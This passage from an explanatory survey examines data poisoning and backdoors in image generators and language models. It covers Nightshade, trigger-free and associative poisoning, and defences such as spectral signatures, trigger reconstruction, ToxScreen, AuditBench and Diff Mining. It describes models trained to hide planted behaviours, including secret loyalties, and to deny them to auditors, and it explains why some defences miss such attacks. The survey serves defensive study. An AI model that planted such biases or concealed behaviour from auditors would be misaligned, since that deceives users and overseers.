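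They then tested two defences that don't require knowing the subject. CROW fine-tunes a suspect model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, on the assumption that backdoors disrupt this smoothness. It failed against Virtual Prompt Injection, whose average negativity rose from 0.38 to 0.40, and it reduced the MMLU score from 0.46 to about 0.40. With all the data poisoned, negativity about OpenAI rose from 0.49 to 0.58 after CROW was applied.

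The other defence, CleanGen, compares the suspect model with a trusted one during text generation. When the suspect model assigns an unusually high probability to a token, CleanGen substitutes the trusted model's choice. This reduced negativity to 0.14 without lowering the MMLU score. However, it requires running two models at once, and the trusted model in this test was the clean base model that the attacker had fine-tuned. A defender whose base model was poisoned in pre-training would have no clean copy. CleanGen also barely affected GREAT, where new angry sentences still succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time.

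Nightshade, from 2023, targets single words that are much more common in image captions, such as "dog". Shan and colleagues first tried simple label flipping, pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs, the model drew cats when asked for dogs, but a reviewer could easily find the mismatched pairs. Nightshade hides the mismatch by slightly changing pictures of dogs so that they still look like dogs to a person but resemble cats in the features the model learns from. In one attack on Stable Diffusion XL, 50 pictures altered this way were likely to make the model draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car.

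Shan and colleagues explain their success partly by what they call concept sparsity: any one subject makes up a small part of even a huge image dataset. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1 per cent of captions, and more than 92 per cent of the nouns they counted appear in less than 0.04 per cent each. This is the same argument as the local poison share, but it isn't enough to explain the result. In a set of 600 million pictures, about 600,000 would have "dog" in their captions. If 100 poisoned pictures were added to those, their local share would be under 0.02 per cent, and under the formula they could have almost no effect.

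Two other factors probably help the attack. Developers often update an existing model on a smaller set of new pictures, which contains fewer clean pictures of dogs. Nightshade's pictures also have more influence than ordinary ones. Genuine pictures of dogs vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel out, but the attacker designs every poisoned picture to push the model in the same direction. The formula gives each example equal weight, so it underestimates the effect of this kind of poison.

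The damage also spreads to related words. Poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts for dragons and for Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. About 250 separate attacks on one model left it unable to draw meaningful pictures of anything. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission. The attack can serve that purpose even if users notice it at once, as they would if they asked for a car and got a cow.

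### Whether a common topic counts as a trigger

Researchers disagree about what to call these attacks. Das and colleagues call a subject such as Joe Biden a semantic trigger and the result a backdoor. The paper on Virtual Prompt Injection likewise calls the subject a "trigger scenario", and Naseh and colleagues use "trigger" for ordinary words. One argument for this usage is that the model has learned to behave differently on certain inputs and normally on the rest, as it would with a secret code word. In both cases, general tests can miss the planted behaviour.

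Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, take the other view. They trained code-generating models on examples in which they had replaced safe code with insecure code and left the descriptions unchanged. In one example, the replacement code changes two settings so that a program no longer checks whether it has connected to a genuine server. A programmer who asks for a similar connection may then get the insecure version. Cotroneo and colleagues distinguish this attack from a backdoor because nobody has to insert a predetermined phrase into the request. Shan and colleagues also say Nightshade needs no trigger.

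The choice of name matters less than how often the condition occurs in ordinary use. A common subject such as Joe Biden lacks the secrecy of a code word, because any tester can ask about him. Clean training data on the same subject may also counteract the poison. In the experiments by Cotroneo and colleagues, insecure code became steadily more common as they raised the poison to about 6 per cent of the training data. This is consistent with an effect that depends on the local poison share when requests also have safe examples.

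By these measures, an attack on a common subject is closer to a trigger-free attack, even though the model has learned a condition. Pairs of words and combinations of tone and intent are harder to classify. Few testers would think to try "president" with "writing", but the attacker still relies on users to write both words, which some will do unprompted.

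## Defences built for flipped labels and triggers

Every defence against poisoning relies on a difference between poisoned and clean data, or between a poisoned and a clean model. Developers look for wrong labels to detect label flipping, and for a small group of unusual training examples or a hidden rule in the finished model to detect backdoors. A trigger-free attack often leaves none of these signs.

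### Testing labels and accuracy

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) removes training examples that make a classifier less accurate. To find them, the developer trains the classifier with and without each example and compares the two versions' accuracy on held-out data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that such methods need roughly as many rounds of retraining as there are examples, which is impractical for deep networks. These methods also miss backdoors, because the developer's test data does not contain the trigger.

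RONI relies on poison lowering accuracy, but a trigger-free attack need not lower it. In the poisoned hospital collection, removing one of the 380 male doctors changes the share of men among doctors from 95.00 to 94.99 per cent, a change far too small to measure. If the held-out photographs come from the same collection, 95 per cent of their doctors are also men. A generator that draws mostly male doctors then fits the test data better, so RONI would tend to keep the poison.

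Another check compares each label with those of similar examples. For instance, a program can flag an example if most of the ten training examples nearest to it have a different label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) mentions a "deep" version of this check, which measures similarity using a network's internal representation of each example (the list of numbers the network computes from it).

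The check works only if correct labels outnumber false ones among the neighbours. If an attacker flips 20 per cent of labels at random, about two neighbours in ten have the wrong label and the majority is usually right. In the earlier example of 200 flips among 250 examples about one group of people, about eight in ten neighbours have the wrong label. The check would then flag the 50 correct examples and keep the 200 false ones.

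This check does not detect associative poisoning, because the nearest neighbours of a picture of a male doctor captioned "a doctor" are other pictures of doctors with the same caption. It might work against Nightshade, though, because the nearest neighbours of Nightshade's altered dog pictures may have captions about cats.

### What a certificate promises

Some defences come with a proof. In one, the developer splits the training data into many separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. If the rule for assigning an example to a part depends only on that example, an attacker who adds one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

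Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a road sign, with 700 for "stop", 200 for "speed limit" and 100 for other signs. To overturn the result, the attacker must move at least 250 votes from "stop" to "speed limit". The developer can therefore certify that no set of 249 added examples would change the answer for this sign. Replacing an example can change two votes, since it removes data from one classifier's training set and adds data to another's, so the certificate covers only 124 replacements.

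This certificate covers a single prediction, so each sign needs its own. A sign gets almost no protection if the vote on it is nearly tied. A developer could count the certified predictions to bound how far an overall rate can move, but a small bias mainly affects the cases close to a tie.

Generators pose a further problem for voting, because a good one should sometimes draw a man and sometimes a woman when asked for a doctor. If 1,000 generators trained on clean data each draw one doctor, about half will draw men, so the vote has almost no margin to certify. Following the majority would also make the output less varied than the training data.

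The developer could instead pick one of the 1,000 generators at random for each picture. Poisoning one part would then change the rate of any feature by at most 0.1 percentage points. But an attacker who wants to make high cheekbones and maleness independent in CelebA has to replace about 14,000 photographs, which is enough to poison every part with 14 of them. Each generator would also have only about 120 photographs to train on.

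Classifiers face a similar trade-off. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that Levine and Feizi's partition method can stay competitively accurate only if it certifies predictions against a limited number of poisoned examples. Many features that a classifier needs appear in only a few training examples, so the small part of the data used to train each classifier may not include them.

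### Looking for a second group in the data

A backdoored classifier gives two kinds of picture the same label for different reasons. It recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its usual features, but recognises a poisoned stop sign by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues look for this difference with activation clustering:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
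2. Record the activity of its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Separate the records by label and compress each one to a few numbers.
4. Divide the records for each label into two clusters.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The fourth step always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so Chen and colleagues propose three tests for the fifth step. The first compares the clusters' sizes, because clean data tended to split into roughly equal halves while poison formed a smaller cluster. The second measures how clearly the clusters separate. The third removes a cluster, retrains the network and checks how it classifies the removed examples. If it mostly assigns them to another class, they are probably poison. In experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clustering separated poisoned examples from clean ones more than 99 per cent of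 the time.

The separation is weaker when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* gives a single-pixel trigger as an example. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the method on backdoors that arise without an attacker, and found that the separation scores of clean and backdoored sets overlapped, with many clean sets looking more suspicious than the backdoored ones.

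Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced, gives each training example a score. For the examples with one label, let *R*(*x*ᵢ) be the network's representation of example *x*ᵢ and *R̄* the average representation. The method subtracts the average from each representation and puts the results in a matrix, one row per example. The top right singular vector *v* of this matrix is the direction in which the examples vary most. The score is

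τᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

An example scores highly if it lies far from the average in that direction. If the developer expects at most a fraction ε of the examples to be poisoned, the method removes the fraction 1.5ε with the highest scores and retrains the network. It therefore always removes some clean examples too.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. In 9 of the 16 tests in their main table, the method removed every poisoned picture. In the worst case 57 remained, but the attack's success rate fell from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent. The method failed when they applied it directly to the pixels, because the trigger stood out enough only in the trained network's representation.

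Later results were less consistent. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the network's internal representations of poisoned pictures closely resembled those of clean ones. Spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, even though the researchers specified which class to search. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction did not always expose poisoned code, and used the top ten.

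### Why the search may remove the wrong photographs

Tran and colleagues also prove when their method can separate poison from clean data. A sufficient condition is

(distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart.

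The hospital collection cannot meet this condition. After the attack, 180 of its 400 doctors are men whom the attacker swapped in, and the other 220 are 200 men and 20 women. Suppose the new men look like the old ones, and let *g* be the distance between the average man and the average woman in the network's representation. The average of the swapped-in photographs is then *g*/11 from the average of the others. The mix of men and women among the others gives them a variance of at least 10*g*²/121, so the squared distance between the two averages is at most 0.1σ², while the condition requires at least 13.3σ².

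The method could make the bias worse. If *v* points from men to women, each woman is 0.95*g* from the overall average and each man only 0.05*g*. The women's scores are about 361 times as high as the men's, so the method deletes the 20 remaining female doctors first.

Activation clustering could make the same mistake. If it splits the doctors into men and women, the women form the small, suspicious cluster. A classifier retrained without them would probably label them as other staff, because every woman left in the collection has that label. The clustering method would count this as further evidence of poisoning.

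Mohus and colleagues argue more generally that defences against backdoors would fail against associative poisoning, because the attack spreads its effect over many ordinary-looking examples and the planted association should produce much the same network activity as a genuine one. They reason from how the defences work and did not test any against the attack. Clustering and spectral methods failed against Phantom Transfer, which is some evidence for the argument, but that attack hides a preference in text rather than rearranging labelled features.

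### When a backdoor is a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues question whether anyone can detect backdoors without making assumptions about the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. The trained classifier became more likely to label any picture with a hat as a cat. The hat is a trigger, but a dataset could also contain many cats in hats by chance.

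Unaltered data also contain features that act like backdoor triggers. Adding a tennis ball to another picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 classifier label a picture "deer". Without assumptions about how natural pictures are distributed, a detector cannot distinguish a hat planted as a trigger from a natural feature such as antlers. Every defence therefore has to make some assumption, such as that poison forms a separate cluster, that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve the classifier's performance on clean data.

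Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength by how much one more example of a feature changes the model. If *g*(*k*) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on *k* other such examples, the strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

Here the output measures how confidently the classifier gives the label in the training data. For a working backdoor, *g* is low when no training example contains the trigger and high when all the poisoned examples are present, so *s* must be large somewhere in between. The defence relies on the assumption that *s* is larger for the trigger than for any other feature that appears in the same number of examples.

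They trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 to find the strongest feature. They used the results to estimate how much each training picture affects the output on every other picture, then searched for a group whose members strongly reinforce one another. In most tests, they removed the most suspicious 10 per cent of pictures and trained a new classifier on the rest. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy on pictures containing the trigger for four of their eight attacks. Higher is better. Before any defence, accuracy on pictures without the trigger was about 86 to 87 per cent.

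| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False labels, 1.5% poison** | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| **False labels, 5% poison** | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
| **Correct labels, 5% poison** | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| **Correct labels, 10% poison** | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

The new method was the only one of the three that worked on all four attacks, but its assumption can fail even for a successful backdoor. In another test with 5 per cent poison, half the data already contained enough triggers to teach the backdoor fully, so further examples made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers had to use random subsets of 30 per cent of the data instead.

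A weak, widespread bias does not fit the assumption. In the silent branding experiments, 150 pictures tied to a trigger phrase raised the logo rate on prompts containing it to 45.5 per cent, or about 0.3 percentage points per picture. Without a trigger, 750 pictures raised the rate to 10.5 per cent, or 0.014 points per picture, less than a twentieth of the effect per picture with a trigger. Many harmless features could easily have a stronger effect.

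Associative poisoning has another advantage over this method, because its features also occur in clean examples. Even if the search identified "male doctor" as a suspicious feature, it would flag the 200 genuine male doctors along with the 180 that the attacker added. The method also requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Mohus and colleagues needed at least four days on one graphics processor to train each generator, so training 100,000 of them would take more than 1,000 years of processor time.

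### Searching the finished model

A developer without the training data can only examine the model. Testing every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token sequences, which would take almost 4,000 years to test at 1,000 a second.

Trigger reconstruction uses the model to guide the search. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, look at every pair of classes and find the smallest change that makes the classifier mistake one for the other. For source class *s* and target class *t*, they solve

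minimise *d*(*v*), such that at least a fraction π of the pictures from *s*, after adding *v*, receive the label *t*

where *v* is a pattern of changes to the pixels and *d* measures its size. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs. If one pair needs a much smaller change than the rest, the classifier probably has a backdoor, and *v* approximates its trigger. The method also allows for pairs that classifiers naturally confuse. It needs clean pictures from each class, but not the original training data.

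The search assumes that a small added pattern activates the backdoor. The hat on the cat breaks this assumption because it covers too many pixels. A trigger-free attack has no such pattern, since its effect already appears in pictures generated from an ordinary prompt.

Pruning removes parts of a network without first finding the trigger. In one version that Chen and colleagues describe, the defender removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, stops when accuracy falls to a set limit, and then retrains the network briefly. This method relies on the backdoor using neurons that clean inputs do not activate. A generator that draws nearly all doctors as men probably uses the same neurons for the bias as for drawing doctors, so they would be active on clean prompts.

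Researchers have also adapted these defences to image generators. According to Mohus and colleagues, the 2023 study that hid a trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise tested two defences, one that perturbs the model's weights and one that limits pixel values at every generation step. Limiting pixel values blocks the trigger while preserving picture quality. It would not stop a learned association between two features, because the association needs no unusual pixel values.

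### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a defender can recover a backdoor's trigger from a poisoned language model. The defender can inspect the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model and can't be certain that it was poisoned. The benchmark, released in July 2026, contains about 800 backdoored models built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

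| Trigger type | Example |
|---|---|
| **Single token** | "pls" added to the prompt |
| **Several tokens** | "the year is 2027", where clean prompts have 2026 |
| **Semantic** | Phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe" |
| **Paraphrase** | A request in Gen-Z slang |
| **Context** | Any discussion of Elon Musk |

Each model's backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a negative tone or criticise one person. Poison made up 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data for most of the models, and 1 or 5 per cent for others.

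The simplest search worked best. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These results don't show how often a real audit would find the trigger, because the researchers had put it on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Such a search could cover every individual token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

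Searches that followed the model's gradients never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, other strings that made the model misbehave. The ranking was also unreliable. In one Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97 per cent of random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the rank did not help identify the trigger. In another Qwen test, the trigger ranked 345th.

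To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the model's weights together affect the model's internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal. This measure tended to fall much further for planted triggers than for jailbreaks. Keeping only strings that reduced the measure to 80 per cent or less of its normal value removed most false candidates but very few real triggers. However, the paper's description of the method gives the threshold as 70 per cent, so the 80 per cent figure needs testing on new models.

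They also found that poisoning shifted scores on TruthfulQA by up to ten percentage points. Backdoors against refusal lowered the score, while those that changed the model's tone raised it. Such a shift could warn a developer of tampering, but measuring it requires a clean version of the model, which the defender in this study does not have.

Pruning gave mixed results. Removing half the attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of the text, reduced compliance with harmful requests from about 21 to 10 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by about a quarter. For backdoors that produce negative text, removing half of the heads or layers cut the success rate from 46 to about 26 per cent, but general ability also fell by a quarter. Removing 90 per cent raised the success rate to between 61 and 81 per cent and reduced MMLU scores to the level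 of guessing. Some of that rise may come from the judge rating broken text as negative.

The Elon Musk attack is topic-activated, and in its strongest version for each model, 55 to 100 per cent of answers about Musk were negative. The paper describes this attack as invisible to a search over tokens unless the defender already suspects the target. A defender who suspects Musk is the target can ask the model about him, but still needs to know how critical a clean model would be for comparison.

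If a bias affects every prompt, adding tokens would change little, because the behaviour would be just as common without them. The ranking would have no outlier, so the defender would have only the overall rate of the behaviour to judge.

Other recent detectors also depend on the form of the attack. According to Hughes and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) recovers poisoned training examples that a model has memorised, but assumes that the same trigger phrase comes before every poisoned prompt. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor.

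Some backdoors can escape every efficient test of a model's behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a malicious trainer who builds a digital signature check into a classifier. If standard cryptography is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Goldwasser and colleagues think an attacker who can only poison the data is unlikely to achieve the same secrecy, because spectral methods can often expose the poisoning.

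A trigger-free bias cannot have this kind of protection, because it has to change the answers to ordinary prompts.

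## Finding and removing a bias that has no trigger

A trigger-free bias changes a model's answers to ordinary prompts, so anyone who can use the model can collect evidence of it. The difficulty is knowing what to measure and what value to expect. An auditor who counts the men in 1,000 pictures of doctors from the poisoned hospital generator will find about 950, but this shows tampering only if the auditor knows that a clean generator would draw about 500.

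### How many outputs an audit needs

Counting takes little work when the auditor has labels and knows what the values would be without poisoning. CelebA has labels for 40 features, which make 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs, and the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of features.

One of the weaker results that Mohus and colleagues got on CelebA was for high cheekbones and maleness in DDPM-IP, where the attack raised the mean MCC by 0.224. When two features are only weakly associated, an MCC measured on *n* outputs has a standard error of about 1/√*n*. To detect a shift of δ, the auditor therefore needs about

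*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂)/δ)²

outputs. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often the auditor will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a rate of 5 per cent. The value of *z*₂ depends on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real shift, and is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent. For one pair, this gives (2.80/0.224)², or about 160 outputs.

An auditor who ran this test on all 780 pairs would expect 39 false alarms from a clean model. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent, they can divide the permitted rate by 780. This raises *z*₁ to about 4.00 and the sample to about 470 pictures. The auditor can test every pair on the same pictures.

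| Attack | Shift in MCC | Outputs for one pair | Outputs for 780 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High cheekbones, male (Diffusion-GAN)** | 0.575 | 25 | 70 |
| **High cheekbones, male (DDPM-IP)** | 0.224 | 160 | 470 |
| **Mouth slightly open, lipstick (DDPM-IP)** | 0.183 | 230 | 700 |
| **Olive oil, eggs (Diffusion-GAN)** | 0.026 | 12,000 | 35,000 |

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the honest MCC. A clean copy of the training data is a poor guide to it, because even clean generators weaken the associations in their training data. For high cheekbones and maleness, the MCC in pictures from clean DDPM-IP models was about 0.18 closer to zero than in the photographs. This gap is almost as large as the effect of the attack, so a typical clean model judged against the photographs would fail the 160-picture test more often than not.

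Pictures from clean models of the same design are a better reference. But if the auditor estimates the clean value from a sample of them, that estimate also has sampling error. With samples of equal size, checking all the pairs takes about 930 pictures from the suspect model and 930 from the clean models.

The calculation also ignores variation between training runs, which generating more pictures would not reduce. If the MCCs of clean models vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single model would have to differ from the average by about 0.4 to be flagged after the correction for 780 pairs. The auditor would miss a shift of 0.224 about 96% of the time.

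The total number of possible feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Forty features form 9,880 groups of three, which a computer can still check, but more than a trillion groups of all sizes. Rare combinations also need far more pictures. If elderly female surgeons appear in one picture in 200, a sample of 470 will contain only two or three of them on average.

### Flagging the strongest associations

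Mohus and colleagues propose a two-stage defence that can work without honest values. First, the developer measures the association between every pair of labelled features in the training data, for example by mutual information, and flags the pairs with the most extreme values. Second, the developer resamples the data, relabels selected examples or runs the attack in reverse until the features in each flagged pair are independent.

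One way to resample is to give each example the weight

*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*) / *P*(*a*, *b*)

where *a* and *b* are its values for the two features. In the poisoned hospital collection, a male doctor gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.5/0.38, or 0.53, and a female doctor gets 0.4 × 0.5/0.02, or 10. Sampling with these weights restores equal numbers of male and female doctors. But the 20 remaining women have to stand in for 200, so the generator sees each of their faces ten times as often and may start to copy them. The developer could delete photographs instead. Keeping as many men as women in each job would leave only 280 of the 1,000 photographs, of which 40 show doctors.

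Mohus and colleagues admit three limits. The defence needs labels, which many datasets lack. Making several pairs independent can use up much of the data. The most serious limit is that many strong associations are true, and some may be stronger than the planted one. In a set of face photographs, beards and maleness would be one of the first pairs to stand out, and a generator trained after the second stage would draw beards on women as often as on men.

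The first stage also can't detect an attack that erases a true association. Such an attack moves the pair toward independence and away from the extremes, so the developer has no reason to flag the pair.

Mohus and colleagues suggest adding a small trusted dataset or a brief expert review of the flagged pairs. With trusted data, the developer could rank pairs by how far they differ from the reference, which would not flag beards but would reveal associations the attacker had erased. In the earlier example, where an attacker controls a tenth of CelebA, the MCC of the whole training set rises by about 0.12. By the formula above, about 1,600 trusted photographs from the same population would usually be enough to detect a shift of that size among 780 pairs. The paper reports no test of the defence, with or without trusted data.

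### Searching without a list of features

An auditor can look for unlabelled features by inspecting outputs in sets, which is how GPT-4o detected a repeated logo. In *AutoDebias* (2025), a model that answers questions about pictures examines a few images generated from one prompt and lists attributes that appear unusually often but weren't in the prompt. These can include clothing and hairstyles, which standard lists of biases tend to omit.

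Small sets of pictures cause false alarms, so *AutoDebias* corrects only attributes that pass a threshold. An attribute that normally appears in half of all pictures will appear in all ten pictures of a set about once in 1,000 sets. If the model checks 100 independent attributes of this kind, at least one will appear in all ten pictures in about 9 per cent of sets.

The auditor also has to choose the prompt. *MineTheGap* (2025) and *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) present programs that search for prompts that produce biased images, without needing a list of biases. In an example from *MineTheGap*, three image generators drew mostly women for "a photo of a nurse". To show how varied the pictures could have been, the paper compares them with pictures from longer prompts that specify gender, race, style and surroundings. *RAIGen* (2026) searches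 for attributes that a generator has learned but seldom draws. These searches need little advance knowledge, but they find inherited biases as readily as planted ones.

If the auditor suspects a particular attribute, paired prompts are more efficient. The auditor writes two prompts that differ only in that attribute, such as the same job application under a man's name and a woman's, and compares the answers. Much of the variation caused by the shared content cancels out. If the scores of the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the auditor needs only a fifth as many prompts as with unrelated prompts.

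Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, measured a difference of this kind in OLMo 2, an open language model. They compared its answers to harmful requests with and without a harmless instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 requests with the instruction, the model gave harmful answers 7.6 per cent of the time, but it rarely did so without the instruction.

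Comparing paired prompts doesn't reveal a bias that affects both versions equally, such as one that puts a logo in every picture. An unbiased model can also answer the two versions differently, since good medical advice can depend on the patient's sex.

### Letting another model ask the questions

In an automated audit, a language model chooses the questions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such audits in *AuditBench* on 56 versions of an open 70-billion-parameter model. They gave each version one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An investigator model then questioned each version and submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

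The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9 per cent when it could also read conversations from Petri, the framework that barely separated poisoned from clean models in *Phantom Transfer*. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. That tool uses another model to write many varied openings, has the suspect model continue each one as plain text, and shows the investigator all the results.

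Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's low score partly to its standard starting instructions, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. Petri's conversations still helped the investigator find some behaviours. The investigator found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the conversations and in 17 without them. However, it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare less often with the conversations (37 runs) than without them (60 runs).

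The best tool helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where it found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and its advantage on these largely disappeared when they had been trained not to confess using the stronger of two methods. This suggests that the tool would be less useful to developers against attacks such as AutoPoison and Virtual Prompt Injection, which also teach by example.

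Investigators can run an automated audit without knowing the target in advance, but it works best on behaviour that shows in a single conversation. It is less suited to finding a planted preference for one brand of printer, which shows only across repeated answers to the same question.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. They run both models on the same general text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 samples from the web. At each position, they calculate

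Δ(*v*) = logit of *v* after fine-tuning − logit of *v* before

for every token *v*, and record the 100 tokens with the largest increases. The tokens that recur most often across all positions indicate what the fine-tuning taught.

They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about AI reward models and then to hide them. The tokens that recurred most often included "Kotlin" and "chocolate". One planted belief was that reward models penalise a feature of the Kotlin programming language, and another was that they favour recipes containing chocolate. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs without any questions about them.

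The paper counts this as identifying the biases, but the researchers matched the tokens to a list they already had. An auditor without the list might take "chocolate" as a subject to ask about, but still wouldn't know what the belief was.

The method needs a clean earlier version of the model. If an attacker planted the bias during pre-training, both versions have it and comparing them reveals little. The signal may also be weaker in practice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing internal activity exposed the training goal in 33 test models, but warns that such traces are artificially strong because realistic training mixes many goals. When Kocher and colleagues mixed in up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, their method still did better than the one in that paper.

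Associative poisoning may be harder to find this way. A language model that learned to associate doctors with men might make "he" more likely in passages about doctors and "she" more likely in passages about other staff. General web text has few such passages, so neither word would necessarily be among the most frequent. The choice of text matters, since Kocher and colleagues found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. Text about hospitals might expose the association, but an auditor would need a reason to choose it.

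### Tracing a bias to its training data

Data attribution is a search for the training examples that caused a known behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri used it to explain a behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2, which began giving harmful answers after DPO on 378,341 preference pairs.

The researchers recorded the pre-DPO model's average internal activity on a harmful answer and on a refusal of the same request. They subtracted the refusal's activity from the harmful answer's and averaged the difference over 150 requests to get a vector for the behaviour. For each training pair, they also subtracted the rejected answer's activity from the preferred answer's. A pair whose vector points in a similar direction to the behaviour's vector probably pushed the model toward harmful answers.

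In many of the top-ranked pairs, the data marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal, so the cause resembled accidental label flipping. To test this, they removed or reversed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers afterwards, which was originally 7.6 per cent. For the last column, a language model chose the pairs by comparing how toxic the two answers were.

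| Change to the data | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by vector | Pairs chosen by language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove 3,000 pairs** | 6.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| **Remove 30,000 pairs** | 6.7% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| **Reverse 3,000 pairs** | 7.7% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| **Reverse 30,000 pairs** | 5.0% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by vector cut harmful answers by 63 per cent, and reversing them cut harmful answers by 78 per cent. But reversing 30,000 random pairs cut harmful answers by about a third, so part of the 78 per cent reduction may not depend on finding the right pairs. Reversing the pairs chosen by vector lowered the score on a mathematics test from 72.5 to 68.2, but removing them did not. Ranking all the pairs by vector cost about $30, compared with $500 using the language model.

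The method requires the training data, an earlier version of the model and examples of the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri first found the behaviour by comparing random user prompts with random training pairs and grouping similar results. The search also returned harmless changes, such as bold titles, so a person still had to interpret the groups.

We can't easily tell how well attribution works in general. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that testing it requires a dataset whose harmful examples are already known. Real collections don't identify theirs, so the paper's experiments use planted ones. Retraining, as Xiao and Aranguri did, avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. In the hospital collection, attribution probably couldn't separate the attacker's photographs from the genuine ones of male doctors, but the developer could use it to see which group to rebalance.

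### Records of where data came from

A provenance record states who supplied each training example, when they supplied it and what has changed since. Such information proved useful with the OLMo 2 data, where Xiao and Aranguri could tell which of 20 language models had written each answer. Some models had supplied far more than their share of the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. Removing everything from the four most overrepresented models cut harmful answers by up to 85 per cent, more than removing any selection of individual pairs did, and didn't lower the mathematics score.

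A developer who knows which source each image came from can also use the rest of the dataset as a reference for each source. In the example where an attacker controls a tenth of CelebA, the MCC between high cheekbones and maleness is about 0.94 in that tenth and −0.24 elsewhere. A few dozen photographs from each source would reveal the difference.

An attacker can make the comparison harder by spreading the photographs over many accounts. Honest sources also differ. For example, hospitals in two countries may employ different proportions of women. Someone with illicit access to the dataset might also alter the provenance record, unless the developer keeps a copy elsewhere. For text from the open web, the record may contain only an address and a date. *Phantom Transfer* recommends combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model.

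### Repairing the model

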